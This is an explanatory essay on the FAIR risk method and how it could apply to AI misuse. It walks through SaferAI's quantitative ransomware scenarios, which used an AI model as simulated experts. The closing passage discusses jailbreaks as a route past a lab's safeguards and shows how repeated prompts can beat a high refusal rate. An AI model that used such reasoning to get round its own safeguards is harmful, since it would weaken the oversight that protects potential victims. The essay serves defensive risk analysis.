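# Estimating how often AI misuse will cause harm: FAIR's threat frequency and control strength

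## How FAIR splits the frequency of loss

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating how often an organisation will suffer a particular kind of loss and how much each loss will cost. Security teams use it mainly to quantify cyber risks, such as data theft or an outage, and to decide whether a proposed defence is worth its price. In the central step, an analyst estimates how many times a year somebody will try to cause the loss and how likely each try is to succeed, then multiplies the two to get the expected number of losses a year.

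The same arithmetic seems to apply to misuse of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models). People try to get a model's help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and the lab that built the model tries to stop them with refusal training, classifiers that screen conversations, identity checks, monitoring, and bans. Hardly anyone has applied FAIR to those safeguards, though several risk models of AI misuse have the same structure. Whether FAIR's terms fit AI misuse depends on their exact meanings, which need some explanation because the terms' names have changed more than once since 2009.

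### Origins

Jack Jones devised FAIR while he was chief information security officer at Nationwide, an American insurer. Kutler's *A VaR Standard for Cyber and Operational Risk* dates the start of the work to 2001. In an interview in the FAIR Institute's *State of the FAIR Movement* (2024), Jones said that one of the company's chief information officers had asked him to justify his budget by how much risk it would remove, in money. Like others in his profession, he had been using "risk" for things like a weak password. He looked the word up in a dictionary and settled on "exposure to loss". He read exposure as the probability or frequency of bad events, and kept asking what drives each part of the definition. He recalled that when his team first applied the result, its "high risk" list shrank by an order of magnitude.

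After Jones published a first white paper, senior people from The Open Group, a consortium that issues technology standards, approached him about making FAIR an open standard. Jones and Alex Hutton, his colleague at a firm named Risk Management Insight, contributed their work. The consortium published its *Risk Taxonomy* standard in January 2009 and reprinted it in *Risk Management* (2011). In October 2013 it added a companion standard, *Risk Analysis*, on how to carry out an analysis. Both standards have gone through several editions since. Linford and Brouch (2025), in *Exciting Updates for the Open FAIR Body of Knowledge and Certification Program*, announced the May 2025 versions. Their changes mostly accommodate a new "governance" function in the cybersecurity framework of the US standards agency NIST, so the definitions in the November 2021 editions remain a good guide.

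The FAIR Institute, a separate non-profit organisation that Jones chaired, maintains its own short statement of the model, *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (FAIR Institute, 2025). Version 3.0 dates from January 2025. The second edition of the textbook *Measuring and Managing Information Risk* (Freund and Jones, 2025) adds material on automating assessments and feeding them with data from security systems. The two organisations and the textbook agree on the model's structure but differ in vocabulary.

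### Down the frequency side of the tree

Risk, for the FAIR Institute, is "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". That definition makes the first fork in a tree of factors, and the frequency branch then forks twice more:

- Loss event frequency
  - Threat event frequency
    - Contact frequency
    - Probability of action
  - Vulnerability
    - Threat capability
    - Control strength

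An analysis begins with a single scenario specific enough for someone to count its occurrences, such as cybercriminals compromising customers' personal data through a phishing email. The Open Group advises analysts to split a scenario in two when it lumps together attackers who differ a lot in capability, route of attack or how often they act, and the worked example below shows why.

*Loss event frequency* is the number of times in a given period, usually a year, that attackers' actions will actually cause the harm named in the scenario. *Threat event frequency* is the number of attempts in the same period, successful or not. A hacker who attacks a web server and gets nowhere has produced a threat event and no loss event. (Attackers are only one case. FAIR also covers storms, equipment failures and the technician who trips over a power cord, but malicious attackers are the case that bears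 on misuse.)

Analysts often miscount attempts because they choose the wrong unit. In the FAIR Institute interview, Jones used phishing as an example. Security professionals who are asked how often phishers attack their company will usually say hundreds or thousands of times a day, because the email filter catches that many messages. Much of that is ordinary spam, and much of the actual phishing is after individual employees' bank details. The rest arrives in campaigns of many emails each, and Jones argues that analysts should count the campaigns. The arithmetic works with any unit, as long as the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds are both measured in it. If a company faces 40 campaigns a year, and each has 500 emails and a 2.5% chance of succeeding, it should expect one loss a year. An analyst who counts the 20,000 emails but still uses 2.5% will forecast 500 losses.

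Threat event frequency itself has two factors. *Contact frequency* is how often an attacker gets into a position to act against the asset. An attacker is in that position with a web application on the public internet if they know it exists and have unimpeded network access to it. Contact may be random, regular or intentional. *Probability of action* is the chance that an attacker who has made contact goes on to attack. It depends on how the attacker judges the value of the prize, the effort required and the risk of getting caught. Four hundred contacts a year with a 10% probability of action give a threat event frequency of forty attempts a year.

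Because this term depends on attackers' perceptions, a defence can work without ever stopping an attack. The Open Group gives the example of a cash machine with new surveillance cameras. Would-be robbers see the cameras and try less often, even though the machine is as easy to break open as before.

*Vulnerability* is the probability that an attempt becomes a loss event. Security people ordinarily use the word for a flaw in software, so it is worth stressing that in FAIR it is a number between 0 and 1. The Open Group offers two ways of getting it. The first is to count, dividing the loss events in some period by the attempts. The second is to compare the attacker with the defences and ask how often the attacker is the stronger:

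vulnerability = Pr(threat capability > control strength)

*Threat capability* is an attacker's ability to defeat defences, given their skill, time and resources. FAIR expresses it as a percentile of all attackers, so an attacker at the 75th percentile is more capable than three quarters of them. *Control strength* is how capable an attacker must be to get through the defences, measured on the same scale. Both depend on the method of attack. For example, a skilled network engineer may be bad at accounting fraud, and antivirus software does nothing against an employee who manipulates the payments system.

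Put together, the frequency side reads:

loss event frequency = contact frequency × probability of action × vulnerability

Multiplying in this way presumes that the factors are independent of one another, which is questionable when attackers can see the defences and respond.

Loss magnitude, the other half of the tree, is the size of the loss from an event. Analysts divide it into primary loss, which follows directly from the event (downtime, repairs), and secondary loss, which comes from the reactions of customers, regulators, courts and other outsiders. The Open Group measures both as money lost by whoever is accountable for the asset. This works for a company insuring its own databases but poorly for AI misuse, because most of the harm would fall on strangers and would count only if it led to costs for the lab, such as a lawsuit. The FAIR Institute does allow non-financial measures of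 loss, and the frequency half of the tree works the same way for any kind of harm.

### One quantity, several names

The lowest branch of the tree has had the most names. The 2009 taxonomy called the strength of the defences "control strength". *Measuring and Managing Information Risk* (Jones and Freund, 2014) called it "difficulty", and the diagram in the FAIR Institute's *The FAIR Model* (2017) calls it "resistance strength", the term that the FAIR Institute and the Open Group both now use. The term "vulnerability" lasted longer. The Open Group still uses it and lists "susceptibility" as a synonym, while the FAIR Institute now uses only "susceptibility".

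| Text | Probability that an attempt succeeds | Strength of the defences |
|---|---|---|
| The Open Group, 2009 taxonomy | Vulnerability | Control strength |
| Jones and Freund, 2014 | Vulnerability | Difficulty |
| FAIR Institute, 2017 | Vulnerability | Resistance strength |
| The Open Group, 2021 | Vulnerability | Resistance strength |
| FAIR Institute, 2025 | Susceptibility | Resistance strength |

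The quantities stayed put while the labels moved. "Vulnerability" and "control strength" are the names used from here on.

### A worked example

The FAIR Institute illustrates the percentile scale with two separate examples, a group of attackers between the 50th and 75th percentiles and a control with a strength between 70 and 90. We can compare the two to show how the calculation works, assuming that attackers and control strength are each spread evenly over their ranges.

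An attempt can succeed only where the ranges overlap, between 70 and 75. The attacker's capability has to fall in the top five points of its 25-point range, which happens one time in five, and control strength has to fall in the bottom five points of its 20-point range, which happens one time in four. When both happen, either value is equally likely to be higher, so the attacker succeeds half the time. The vulnerability is therefore 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/40, or 2.5%.

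With forty attempts a year, the expected number of loss events is 40 × 0.025 = 1. That does not make a loss certain. Some years will bring two or three and others none. If losses arrive independently and at a steady average rate, their number in a year follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−λ)

where λ is the expected number per year and e is about 2.718. For λ = 1 that comes to 63%, with a 26% chance of two or more. For rare events the conversion hardly matters: the FAIR Institute treats one loss in twenty years as a 5% chance in the next twelve months, and the formula gives 4.9%. It matters a good deal once the expected number gets near one.

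If the attackers move up ten points, to between the 60th and the 85th percentile, and the defences stay the same, the overlap grows from five points to fifteen. The attacker falls inside it three times in five and the control three times in four, so vulnerability is 3/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 22.5%. Forty attempts now yield nine expected losses a year instead of one, and at least one loss is all but certain. Vulnerability rises ninefold when the overlap triples because, in this set-up, it grows with the square of the overlap. From the original positions, five extra points of control strength would close the overlap and bring the forecast to zero. Two sensible analysts could easily disagree by five or ten percentile points.

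The success rate also depends mainly on the most capable attackers in the group, and much less on their average capability. An attacker drawn at random from the whole population would beat these same controls 20% of the time. Attackers between the 50th and 75th percentiles are more capable on average but succeed an eighth as often, because none of them are in the top quarter. Mixing different types of attacker in one scenario is therefore a bad idea.

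A low loss event frequency can have different causes, and The Open Group has warning labels for two of them. The frequency is "fragile" if many people are trying and a single preventive control stops them all. It is "unstable" if losses are rare only because hardly anyone tries, as with a rogue database administrator, against whom most organisations have no effective defence. Two scenarios with the same forecast can therefore go wrong in different ways, one because the control fails and the other because more people try.

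### Ranges and simulation

If the analyst in the example had used single numbers instead of ranges, the estimate would have missed all of the risk, which comes from unusual encounters. The midpoint of the attackers' range is 62.5 and the midpoint of control strength is 80, so the typical attacker always loses and vulnerability is zero. It is still zero after the attackers move up ten points.

FAIR analysts therefore enter ranges. The Open Group says each range should be wide enough that the analyst is 90% confident it contains the true value, with a 5% chance that the value falls below the range and a 5% chance that it falls above. To check this, it recommends a test from Douglas Hubbard, who writes about measurement. The analyst chooses between winning $1,000 if the true value lies inside the range and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. An analyst who prefers the wheel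 is less than 90% confident and should widen the range.

Combining ranges by hand soon becomes impractical, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for each uncertain input to produce a distribution of results. To find vulnerability, a computer draws one value for threat capability and one for control strength, checks whether capability exceeds strength, and repeats the comparison thousands of times. Vulnerability is the share of comparisons in which capability is greater. To simulate a year, the computer draws a threat event frequency, multiplies it by vulnerability to get the expected number of losses, draws an actual number from a Poisson distribution with that mean, and assigns each loss a cost. After thousands of simulated years, the analyst can report the average annual loss, or the annual loss that only one year in ten exceeds.

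Uncertainty in the inputs carries through to the output. If the number of attempts in the first version of the example could be anywhere from 20 to 80, expected losses range from 0.5 to 2 a year, and the chance of at least one loss ranges from 39% to 86%.

The shape that the analyst gives each range matters as much as its ends. An even spread is one option. Another common one is the triangular distribution, which peaks at a most likely value and tapers to nothing at both ends. Here is the same example under each, with the triangles peaking at the midpoints:

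| Attackers' range | Even spread | Triangular |
|---|---|---|
| 50th to 75th percentile | 2.5%, or 1 loss a year | 0.17%, or 1 loss in 15 years |
| 60th to 85th percentile | 22.5%, or 9 losses a year | 13%, or about 5 losses a year |

In the top row, the choice of distribution, which many people would regard as a technicality, changes the forecast by a factor of fifteen. The FAIR standards leave this choice to the analyst. The FAIR Institute lists as a "misperception" the idea that FAIR mandates the PERT distribution (a smoother relative of the triangle), and says that no statistical method is compulsory. The Open Group tells analysts to pick whatever best reflects their knowledge. That is reasonable for a general standard, but it means that a reader who knows only that an analyst used FAIR knows little about how the analyst arrived at a number.

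A range for control strength may describe real variation, as when some customers choose strong passwords and others weak ones, so each attempt meets a different defence. It may instead describe the analyst's uncertainty about a single defence that all forty attempts will meet. The expected number of losses is one a year in both cases, but the chance of at least one loss differs. If control strength has one true value, equally likely to be anywhere between 70 and 90, there is a 75% chance that it is above 75, in which case nobody in the weaker group can get through. There is a 25% chance that it is lower, in which case losses average four a year. The chance of at least one loss in the coming year is then about 22%, compared with 63% in the earlier calculation. A lab that puts the same safeguards in front of every user is probably closer to this second case.

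### The trouble with percentiles

The percentile scale is the weakest part of this method, and the organizations that maintain FAIR come close to admitting it. The Open Group compares control strength to the rated strength of a rope, which is given in pounds per square inch and stays the same whatever load the rope carries. Information security has no such unit of force, so FAIR uses percentiles instead. The FAIR Institute describes threat capability as an "abstract measurement (rather than an empirical one)" and also calls control strength "abstract". Nobody has ranked the world's attackers, so an analyst who enters "70 to 90" is making a judgement about a hypothetical ranking.

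The Open Group does not make clear which attackers the percentile scale ranks. One of its definitions ranks attackers "within a Threat Community", meaning the group under study. But its example puts a password at the 80th percentile and the community attacking it at around the 90th, which makes sense only if the scale ranks attackers in general. If members of a group were ranked only against each other, they would necessarily fill the whole scale.

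A ranking also doesn't register a change that makes all attackers more capable. If a new tool makes every attacker twice as able, they all keep their old percentiles. The analyst has to enter the change as a *fall* in control strength, even though the defences haven't changed, and an analyst who forgets will forecast no change. The rope's rating doesn't have this problem. The limitation is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use FAIR for a technology whose main danger is that it makes attackers more capable.

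Analysts using FAIR can often avoid estimating the factors at the bottom of its tree. The Open Group tells them to work at the highest level their data will support. If the loss has happened often enough recently, they can estimate loss event frequency directly. If there are no past losses, the defences have changed, or the records of attempts are better than the records of losses, they step down one level to threat event frequency and vulnerability. They can estimate vulnerability directly as the fraction of attempts that succeed. They turn to threat capability and control strength last, mainly to compare possible defences. The Open Group warns that working at lower levels often makes the estimates more abstract and difficult without improving the analysis.

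FAIR also does not prescribe where the numbers come from. Analysts often use expert judgement, but the FAIR Institute stresses that the standard does not require it and that logs and industry data are equally acceptable. An analyst can therefore adopt FAIR's split between attempts and success, then estimate the probability of success from test results without using percentiles. For AI safeguards, the split looks like the more promising part of FAIR to adopt.

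### Bayesian networks and live data

*Incorporating FAIR into Bayesian Network for Numerical Assessment of Loss Event Frequencies* (Le, Chen and colleagues, 2018) rebuilds the tree as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each one has a table or formula giving its probabilities for every state of the variables that feed it. The paper deals with threats to smart electricity grids. As applied there, FAIR sorts threats into five classes of loss event frequency, and many threats can land in the same class with nothing to rank them. The network produces numbers that can be used to rank threats within a class.

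Wang, Neil and Fenton (2019), in *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, went further and rebuilt the whole model as a Bayesian network. They objected partly to The Open Group's spreadsheet tool, which accepts only triangular inputs, whatever the standard may permit, and uses numerical approximations. They compared the tool and their own network with a plain simulation of a million draws. With triangular inputs, both came about equally close to the simulation's results. The network was more accurate when the frequency of loss had a long tail, as it might if a quiet year can give way to a burst of attacks. They also added a step-by-step model of an attack and a game-theoretic model of a defender choosing among defences, neither of which fits into FAIR's fixed tree. Somebody still has to estimate the network's inputs, such as how capable the attackers are.

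In *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, Peters and Eian (2026) argue that FAIR defines the factors and how they relate, but gives no complete procedure for getting the data, choosing distributions and checking them. They estimated loss event frequency directly for each machine instead of deriving it from the factors below it in FAIR's tree. Their data covered 110,924 machines at 23 organisations over twelve weeks. They counted a loss event when a machine appeared in a security incident, which happened in 0.134% of machine-weeks. They trained a statistical model on each week's security data to forecast the next week's incidents. Given one machine that went on to have an incident and one that did not, the model rated the first as riskier about 90% of the time.

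The same data fit the Poisson formula poorly. The best predictor of an incident on a machine was an incident on that machine the week before. Total counts also varied far more than they would if machines suffered incidents independently, even after the researchers had corrected the average forecast. When losses cluster like this, an expected rate of one a year means less than a 63% chance of at least one, and the bad years are worse than the formula predicts. An analyst with only a handful of past events, or none, could not detect this clustering, which Peters and Eian saw in data from tens of thousands of machines with a steady supply of incidents.

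## The case for estimating AI misuse as attempts times success

The FAIR Institute has a playbook for AI risk, FAIR-AIR, but it takes the point of view of a company protecting itself. In a typical scenario, an employee pastes confidential data into a chatbot, or a criminal uses AI to attack the company's network, and the analyst estimates how often this will happen and what it will cost the company. If somebody uses a lab's model to extort money from a hospital, the hospital's analysts could use FAIR-AIR to estimate the hospital's losses, but the lab's analysts using the same method would leave those losses out.

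The fullest attempt to count the harm to the victims comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In December 2025 its researchers and their co-authors released three linked papers, covering the role of risk modelling, a method for doing it, and nine kinds of cyberattack. They did not set out to apply FAIR, and they use their own terms apart from citing the FAIR Institute for the point that cyber risk is suited to quantification. But their model also multiplies attempts by the chance of success, so it is good evidence of what FAIR's split can do for AI misuse.

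### Why put a number on it

Frontier labs mostly manage misuse with if-then rules. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the lab applies certain safeguards. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a capability is only the source of a risk. The harm also depends on who wants to use the capability, whom they attack, how well the victims defend themselves and what else the attacker has to get right. A lab that measures only capability cannot work out how much a safeguard reduces the harm, or whether the reduction is enough. It may also approve two capabilities that look tolerable separately but are dangerous together.

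An estimate of harm can be compared with a limit. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, requires that failures that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying by one aircraft. A comparable statement for AI would be that if a model scores above a certain level on a given benchmark, there is 90% confidence that it will add to a category of crime whose expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year. A regulator or a lab could then argue about whether $1 billion is too much.

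Numbers also make errors in a forecast easier to find. Almost any outcome is consistent with a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage is hard to defend if damage hardly changes. If the forecaster derived the tenfold rise from separate assumptions, critics can say which one they reject. Murray and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They took twelve probabilities for the steps of a cyberattack, falsified three of them, wrote false justifications to match, and sent the set to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. A test with one reviewer and three planted errors doesn't prove much, but he could hardly have identified specific errors in a rating of "high".

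*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) credits risk modelling with part of the large safety gains in nuclear power and aviation. Both industries moved from qualitative to quantitative assessment over decades, refining their methods and learning from accidents. The SaferAI researchers present their own rough numbers as the start of a similar process. The nuclear industry also set a precedent for relying on experts' estimates where there is too little data.

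This precedent supports using probabilities for only part of AI safety. Touzet and colleagues found that all five sectors they examined (nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic rules, which must be met however unlikely the accident. They want the same combination for AI, but developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so they can offer few firm guarantees about how those systems will behave. Learning from experience will also be harder, because AI capabilities and crime trends are changing at the same time, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methods paper. When damage rises, it is hard to tell how much of the rise AI caused.

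### Four factors in place of FAIR's tree

The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking.
2. Break each scenario down into factors that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, which for now means benchmarks.
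5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that performed at a given level on the benchmark.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

The factors multiply together:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

They map onto FAIR as follows:

| SaferAI | FAIR |
|---|---|
| Number of actors × attempts per actor per year | Threat event frequency |
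| Probability that an attempt succeeds | Vulnerability |
| The product of the three factors above | Loss event frequency |
| Damage per successful attack | Loss magnitude |

FAIR divides the number of attempts into contact frequency and probability of action. Murray and colleagues instead divide it into how many people make attempts and how many each makes, because AI could plausibly affect the two differently, by drawing in newcomers and by speeding up criminals who are already active. They have experts estimate the probability of success directly for each level of AI capability, which avoids the problem with FAIR's percentile scale. They measure damage as the worldwide total for all victims in the scenario, which removes the main obstacle to using FAIR for misuse.

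To estimate the probability of success, the researchers split an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what hackers do. It has fourteen "tactics", such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to others on the network. An attacker must succeed at every tactic that the scenario includes, so the probabilities multiply, each one conditional on success at the step before:

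P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

To keep the number of estimates manageable, the researchers assume that each step either works or fails. Real attacks are less clear-cut. For example, a break-in may work but leave traces that get the attacker caught later.

### A ransomware attack before AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios and published one baseline in full. In that baseline, criminal groups of about ten people with around $1 million in funding rent ransomware from a larger operation. They break into companies of 75 to 250 employees through unpatched internet-facing software, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom.

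Nobody has a register of such groups, so the researchers estimated their number from a larger one. They assumed 700 "affiliates" (criminals who rent ransomware), of which 200 are groups of the right size and skill. They then assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remainder after that get in through a software flaw. That makes about ten groups, with a range from 1 to 40. The second 40% is especially uncertain. The researchers chose it because it was the most directly usable figure, but they also quote figures of 83% to 96% for ransomware cases that involve data theft, though not always alongside encryption.

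In this scenario, an attempt means launching an exploit against a system the group has already found to be vulnerable, so scanning the internet for targets does not count. As in Jack Jones's phishing example, the estimate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. One published figure of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 works out to roughly 160,000 for each person in the business, presumably because it includes every scan or malicious email. The researchers estimated about 150 attempts a year from a group's working hours, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the need to collect a ransom about once a month. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

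The group then has to complete nine steps. It must break in (60% chance of success), run its code (50%), gain administrator rights (70%), find its way around the network (85%), spread to other machines (65%), collect data (90%), keep control of its malware from outside (90%), get the data out (85%) and encrypt the files (80%). Each step has at least a 50% chance of success, but the whole attack works only 6.4% of the time.

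A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. Most of that is the $650,000 cost of recovery. The rest is an average ransom of $165,000, on the assumption that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. The baseline is therefore:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

In FAIR's terms, there are 2,000 threat events a year, a vulnerability of 6.4%, and 128 loss events.

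Publishing the assumptions lets a critic say exactly which number to change and how much difference it would make. For example, the figure of 350 attempts came from records suggesting that each person involved carries out three or four successful attacks a year. To turn successes into attempts, the researchers divided by a success rate of about 10%, but their own final figure is 6.4%. With that figure, the same records would imply about 550 attempts per group. The finished baseline gives each group about 13 successes a year, or 1.3 per person, roughly a third of what the records suggest. The researchers gave more weight to the working-hours estimate, and they also checked the total against outside data. If everyone in the business earned ransoms at the rate the model implies, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to a published figure of $813 million for 2024.

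The calculation also shows that attempts and success are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. Recorded attacks are mostly successful ones, and two of the three estimates of attempts depend on a guess about the success rate. The Open Group advises working at the highest level the data support, so a FAIR analyst would probably estimate the 128 successful attacks directly. Separating the two factors becomes useful when the scenario includes AI, which could raise the success rate by writing better exploits or raise the number of attempts by tempting new people into crime.

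### Adding AI to the scenario

The researchers used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" hacking exercises, and the fastest human team's time on each one measures its difficulty. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from schemes that pay people to report flaws. Its tasks have no reliable difficulty ranking, so the researchers had a language model rank them and a human expert check a sample.

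For the ransomware scenario, BountyBench informs the estimates of actors, attempts and the early steps of the attack, while Cybench informs the later steps and the damage. Some of these pairings are weak. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI can negotiate a ransom, but Cybench is used for that step partly because good encryption might strengthen the attacker's position.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts had to imagine an AI that can reliably solve a particular task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimated, for example, how many groups would attempt this kind of attack with such an AI's help. Each expert was asked for fifty estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the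 expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts first worked alone, then met online to discuss their reasons, and then made a second round of estimates.

The experts' discussion supports the claim that numbers help people find where they disagree. On the number of actors, some experts argued that barriers other than technical skill keep people out of the ransomware business. LockBit, once one of the largest operations, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new affiliates, which AI doesn't help with. Others thought newcomers could work without an affiliation and reuse old ransomware code, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement. Someone replied that an extortionist without a known name isn't a credible threat. On attempts, the experts broadly agreed that AI could save a lot of time, but they disagreed about whether a gang would want to spend that time on more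 attacks and risk attracting the police.

Estimates of quantities (actors, attempts and damage) varied far more between experts than estimates of probabilities, and the spread in quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of criminals has no such limit. In FAIR's split, threat event frequency is a quantity and vulnerability is a probability, so the experts in this study disagreed most about the number of attempts and the damage.

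Individual estimates varied in quality. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the baseline they had been shown. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Some experts consistently reported wider ranges when their guesses were far from everyone else's, as might be expected, but for others the width of the range was almost unrelated to how far the guess was from the rest.

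### Simulated experts, and a result for the ransomware scenario

Because a study like this takes skilled people weeks or months, the researchers used simulated experts for the eight other scenarios. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of Anthropic's newest models, five invented personas, such as a threat intelligence analyst and a malware engineer, and asked each for estimates with reasons. One human expert reviewed the results for implausible values. The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench as the level of "current" AI for that benchmark, so the model was in effect estimating how much a system like itself would help criminals.

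The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. Multiplying the factors compounds these differences, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten. The human average is also unreliable, because a small share of very high values pulls it above the middle half of the distribution.

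Murray and colleagues published the simulated experts' figures for each factor, and the table below compares the most likely values with the baseline. "Current AI" means the best systems of October 2025, and "benchmarks solved" means an AI that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks. The last row multiplies the rows above it, which is how the researchers calculated their $102 million.

| | No AI | Current AI (October 2025) | Benchmarks solved |
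|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected damage per year | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

By this estimate, the AI of late 2025 multiplies expected damage by about two and a half, and an AI that has mastered the benchmarks multiplies it by between five and six. The higher chance of success accounts for more of the increase than any other factor. Small improvements at several steps combine to raise that chance. The chance of getting the group's code to run rises from 50% to 61%, of breaking in from 60% to 66%, and of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 76%.

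Multiplying most likely values is only a rough check, and the researchers warn against using it to combine experts' beliefs. Their simulation draws a value for every factor from one expert at a time, so an expert who expects AI to help a lot with one step carries that view through the whole calculation. For current AI, the most likely total in the simulation is $103 million. This figure is not comparable with the baseline of $102 million, so their closeness does not show that AI has changed nothing. When lopsided distributions are multiplied, the most likely product can be far below the product of the most likely values.

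The range around that total is more informative. The simulation gives a 5% chance that annual damage is below $8.8 million and a 5% chance that it is above $1.75 billion. The top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, a much larger difference than an increase of two and a half times. These estimates come from the simulated experts, who were less uncertain than the humans.

### Results across the nine scenarios

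The other scenarios range from amateurs who send phishing emails and redirect a company's invoices to state-sponsored sabotage of electricity networks and espionage against a weapons manufacturer. Between these are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that flood a website with traffic, and ransomware against large companies. Expected harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the amateur phishing scenario. The estimates rose significantly again with an AI that had solved both benchmarks.

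The rise in expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios is less striking because the researchers had left out any scenario in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell when attackers used AI. The simulated experts' stated reason was that the AI of the time could mislead skilled operators and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also attributed the fall to a change in the shape of the ranges. Some of the baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, with a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Cutting off the tail lowers the average even if nobody believes the risk has gone down. The shape of a range mattered in the same way in the worked FAIR example.

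All four factors contributed to the increase in harm, and none dominated across the scenarios. The number of attempts per actor was never the most important, since the simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would attract more police attention and require more infrastructure. AI also increased the total number of attacks, especially in the phishing and data-theft scenarios. If AI does affect both the number of attempts and their chance of success, a lab that tests only whether its model makes attacks more likely to succeed will miss some of the harm.

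However, the number of attempts and the success rate are not independent. Murray and colleagues point out in the methods paper that more people will presumably try attacks if they succeed more often. Their model captures this only indirectly, when experts raise both estimates because they imagine a more capable AI. The model also handles rare catastrophes poorly, because the experts estimate averages and can't describe extreme events separately. The researchers recommend modelling such events separately. This gap is larger for biological weapons than for ransomware against small companies. The researchers hope to extend the method to biological weapons, for which others have already made forecasts.

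### The missing safeguards

These calculations do not include a lab's safeguards. The 6.4% in the ransomware scenario reflects how well small companies defend their networks. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) or by modifying a model whose weights anyone can download. They justify this assumption by arguing that even frontier models were still prone to jailbreaking, so determined attackers could access most capabilities.

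They suggest that a later version could add a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. This would resemble the exposure multiplier, which scales expected harm according to how a lab releases a model, but it would have to apply only to the harm that AI adds. Suppose that half the groups in the ransomware scenario got past the safeguards. Expected damage would then be about $180 million, halfway between the $102 million expected without AI and the $260 million expected with it. Halving the whole $260 million would give $130 million, which would wrongly credit the lab with preventing crimes that don't require AI.

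The omission weakens the case against capability thresholds. One of the main complaints about if-then rules was that a lab can't use them to work out how much its safeguards reduce risk, and it can't use the nine risk models for that either. The models estimate something closer to the harm if every attacker in the scenario had an unprotected AI. They also leave out any new defences victims might adopt in response, because the researchers expect attackers to take up AI faster than defenders do. Both choices raise the estimates, while the simulated experts' caution about quantities lowers them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

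Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They have more confidence in comparisons, such as which step of an attack benefits most from AI. This is reasonable, but harm apparently fell in two scenarios, which suggests that even the direction of a change needs checking against the simulated experts' reasons.

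The benchmarks have also quickly become outdated. The best Cybench score in the study was 55%, and models have since come close to solving the whole benchmark. The "benchmarks solved" estimates therefore now apply to the later steps of the ransomware attack and the damage it does, and they cannot rise any further even if the next model is more capable. One of the researchers' requirements for an indicator was that the best models still score well below the maximum, and Cybench no longer meets it. To keep the estimates current, the researchers would have to choose a harder benchmark and ask the experts the questions again.

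## The case for scoring safeguards by the effort they cost an attacker

Murray and colleagues leave safeguards out of their risk models, and they expect this omission to matter more as safeguards improve. They suggest adding a probability that an attacker gets full access. An analyst could instead treat safeguards as a delay, assuming that a determined attacker can usually get past them eventually, and measure how much work that takes.

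A model's pass rate on a safety test does not measure how much effort an attacker needs to get past its safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the harmful prompts in a test. An attacker whose prompt fails can send another, and if each one has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At a minute each, 300 prompts take five hours. If the lab bans a user after three harmful prompts, and opening a new account takes a week, the same 300 prompts take nearly two years, even though the refusal rate is still 99%.

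### A unit for control strength

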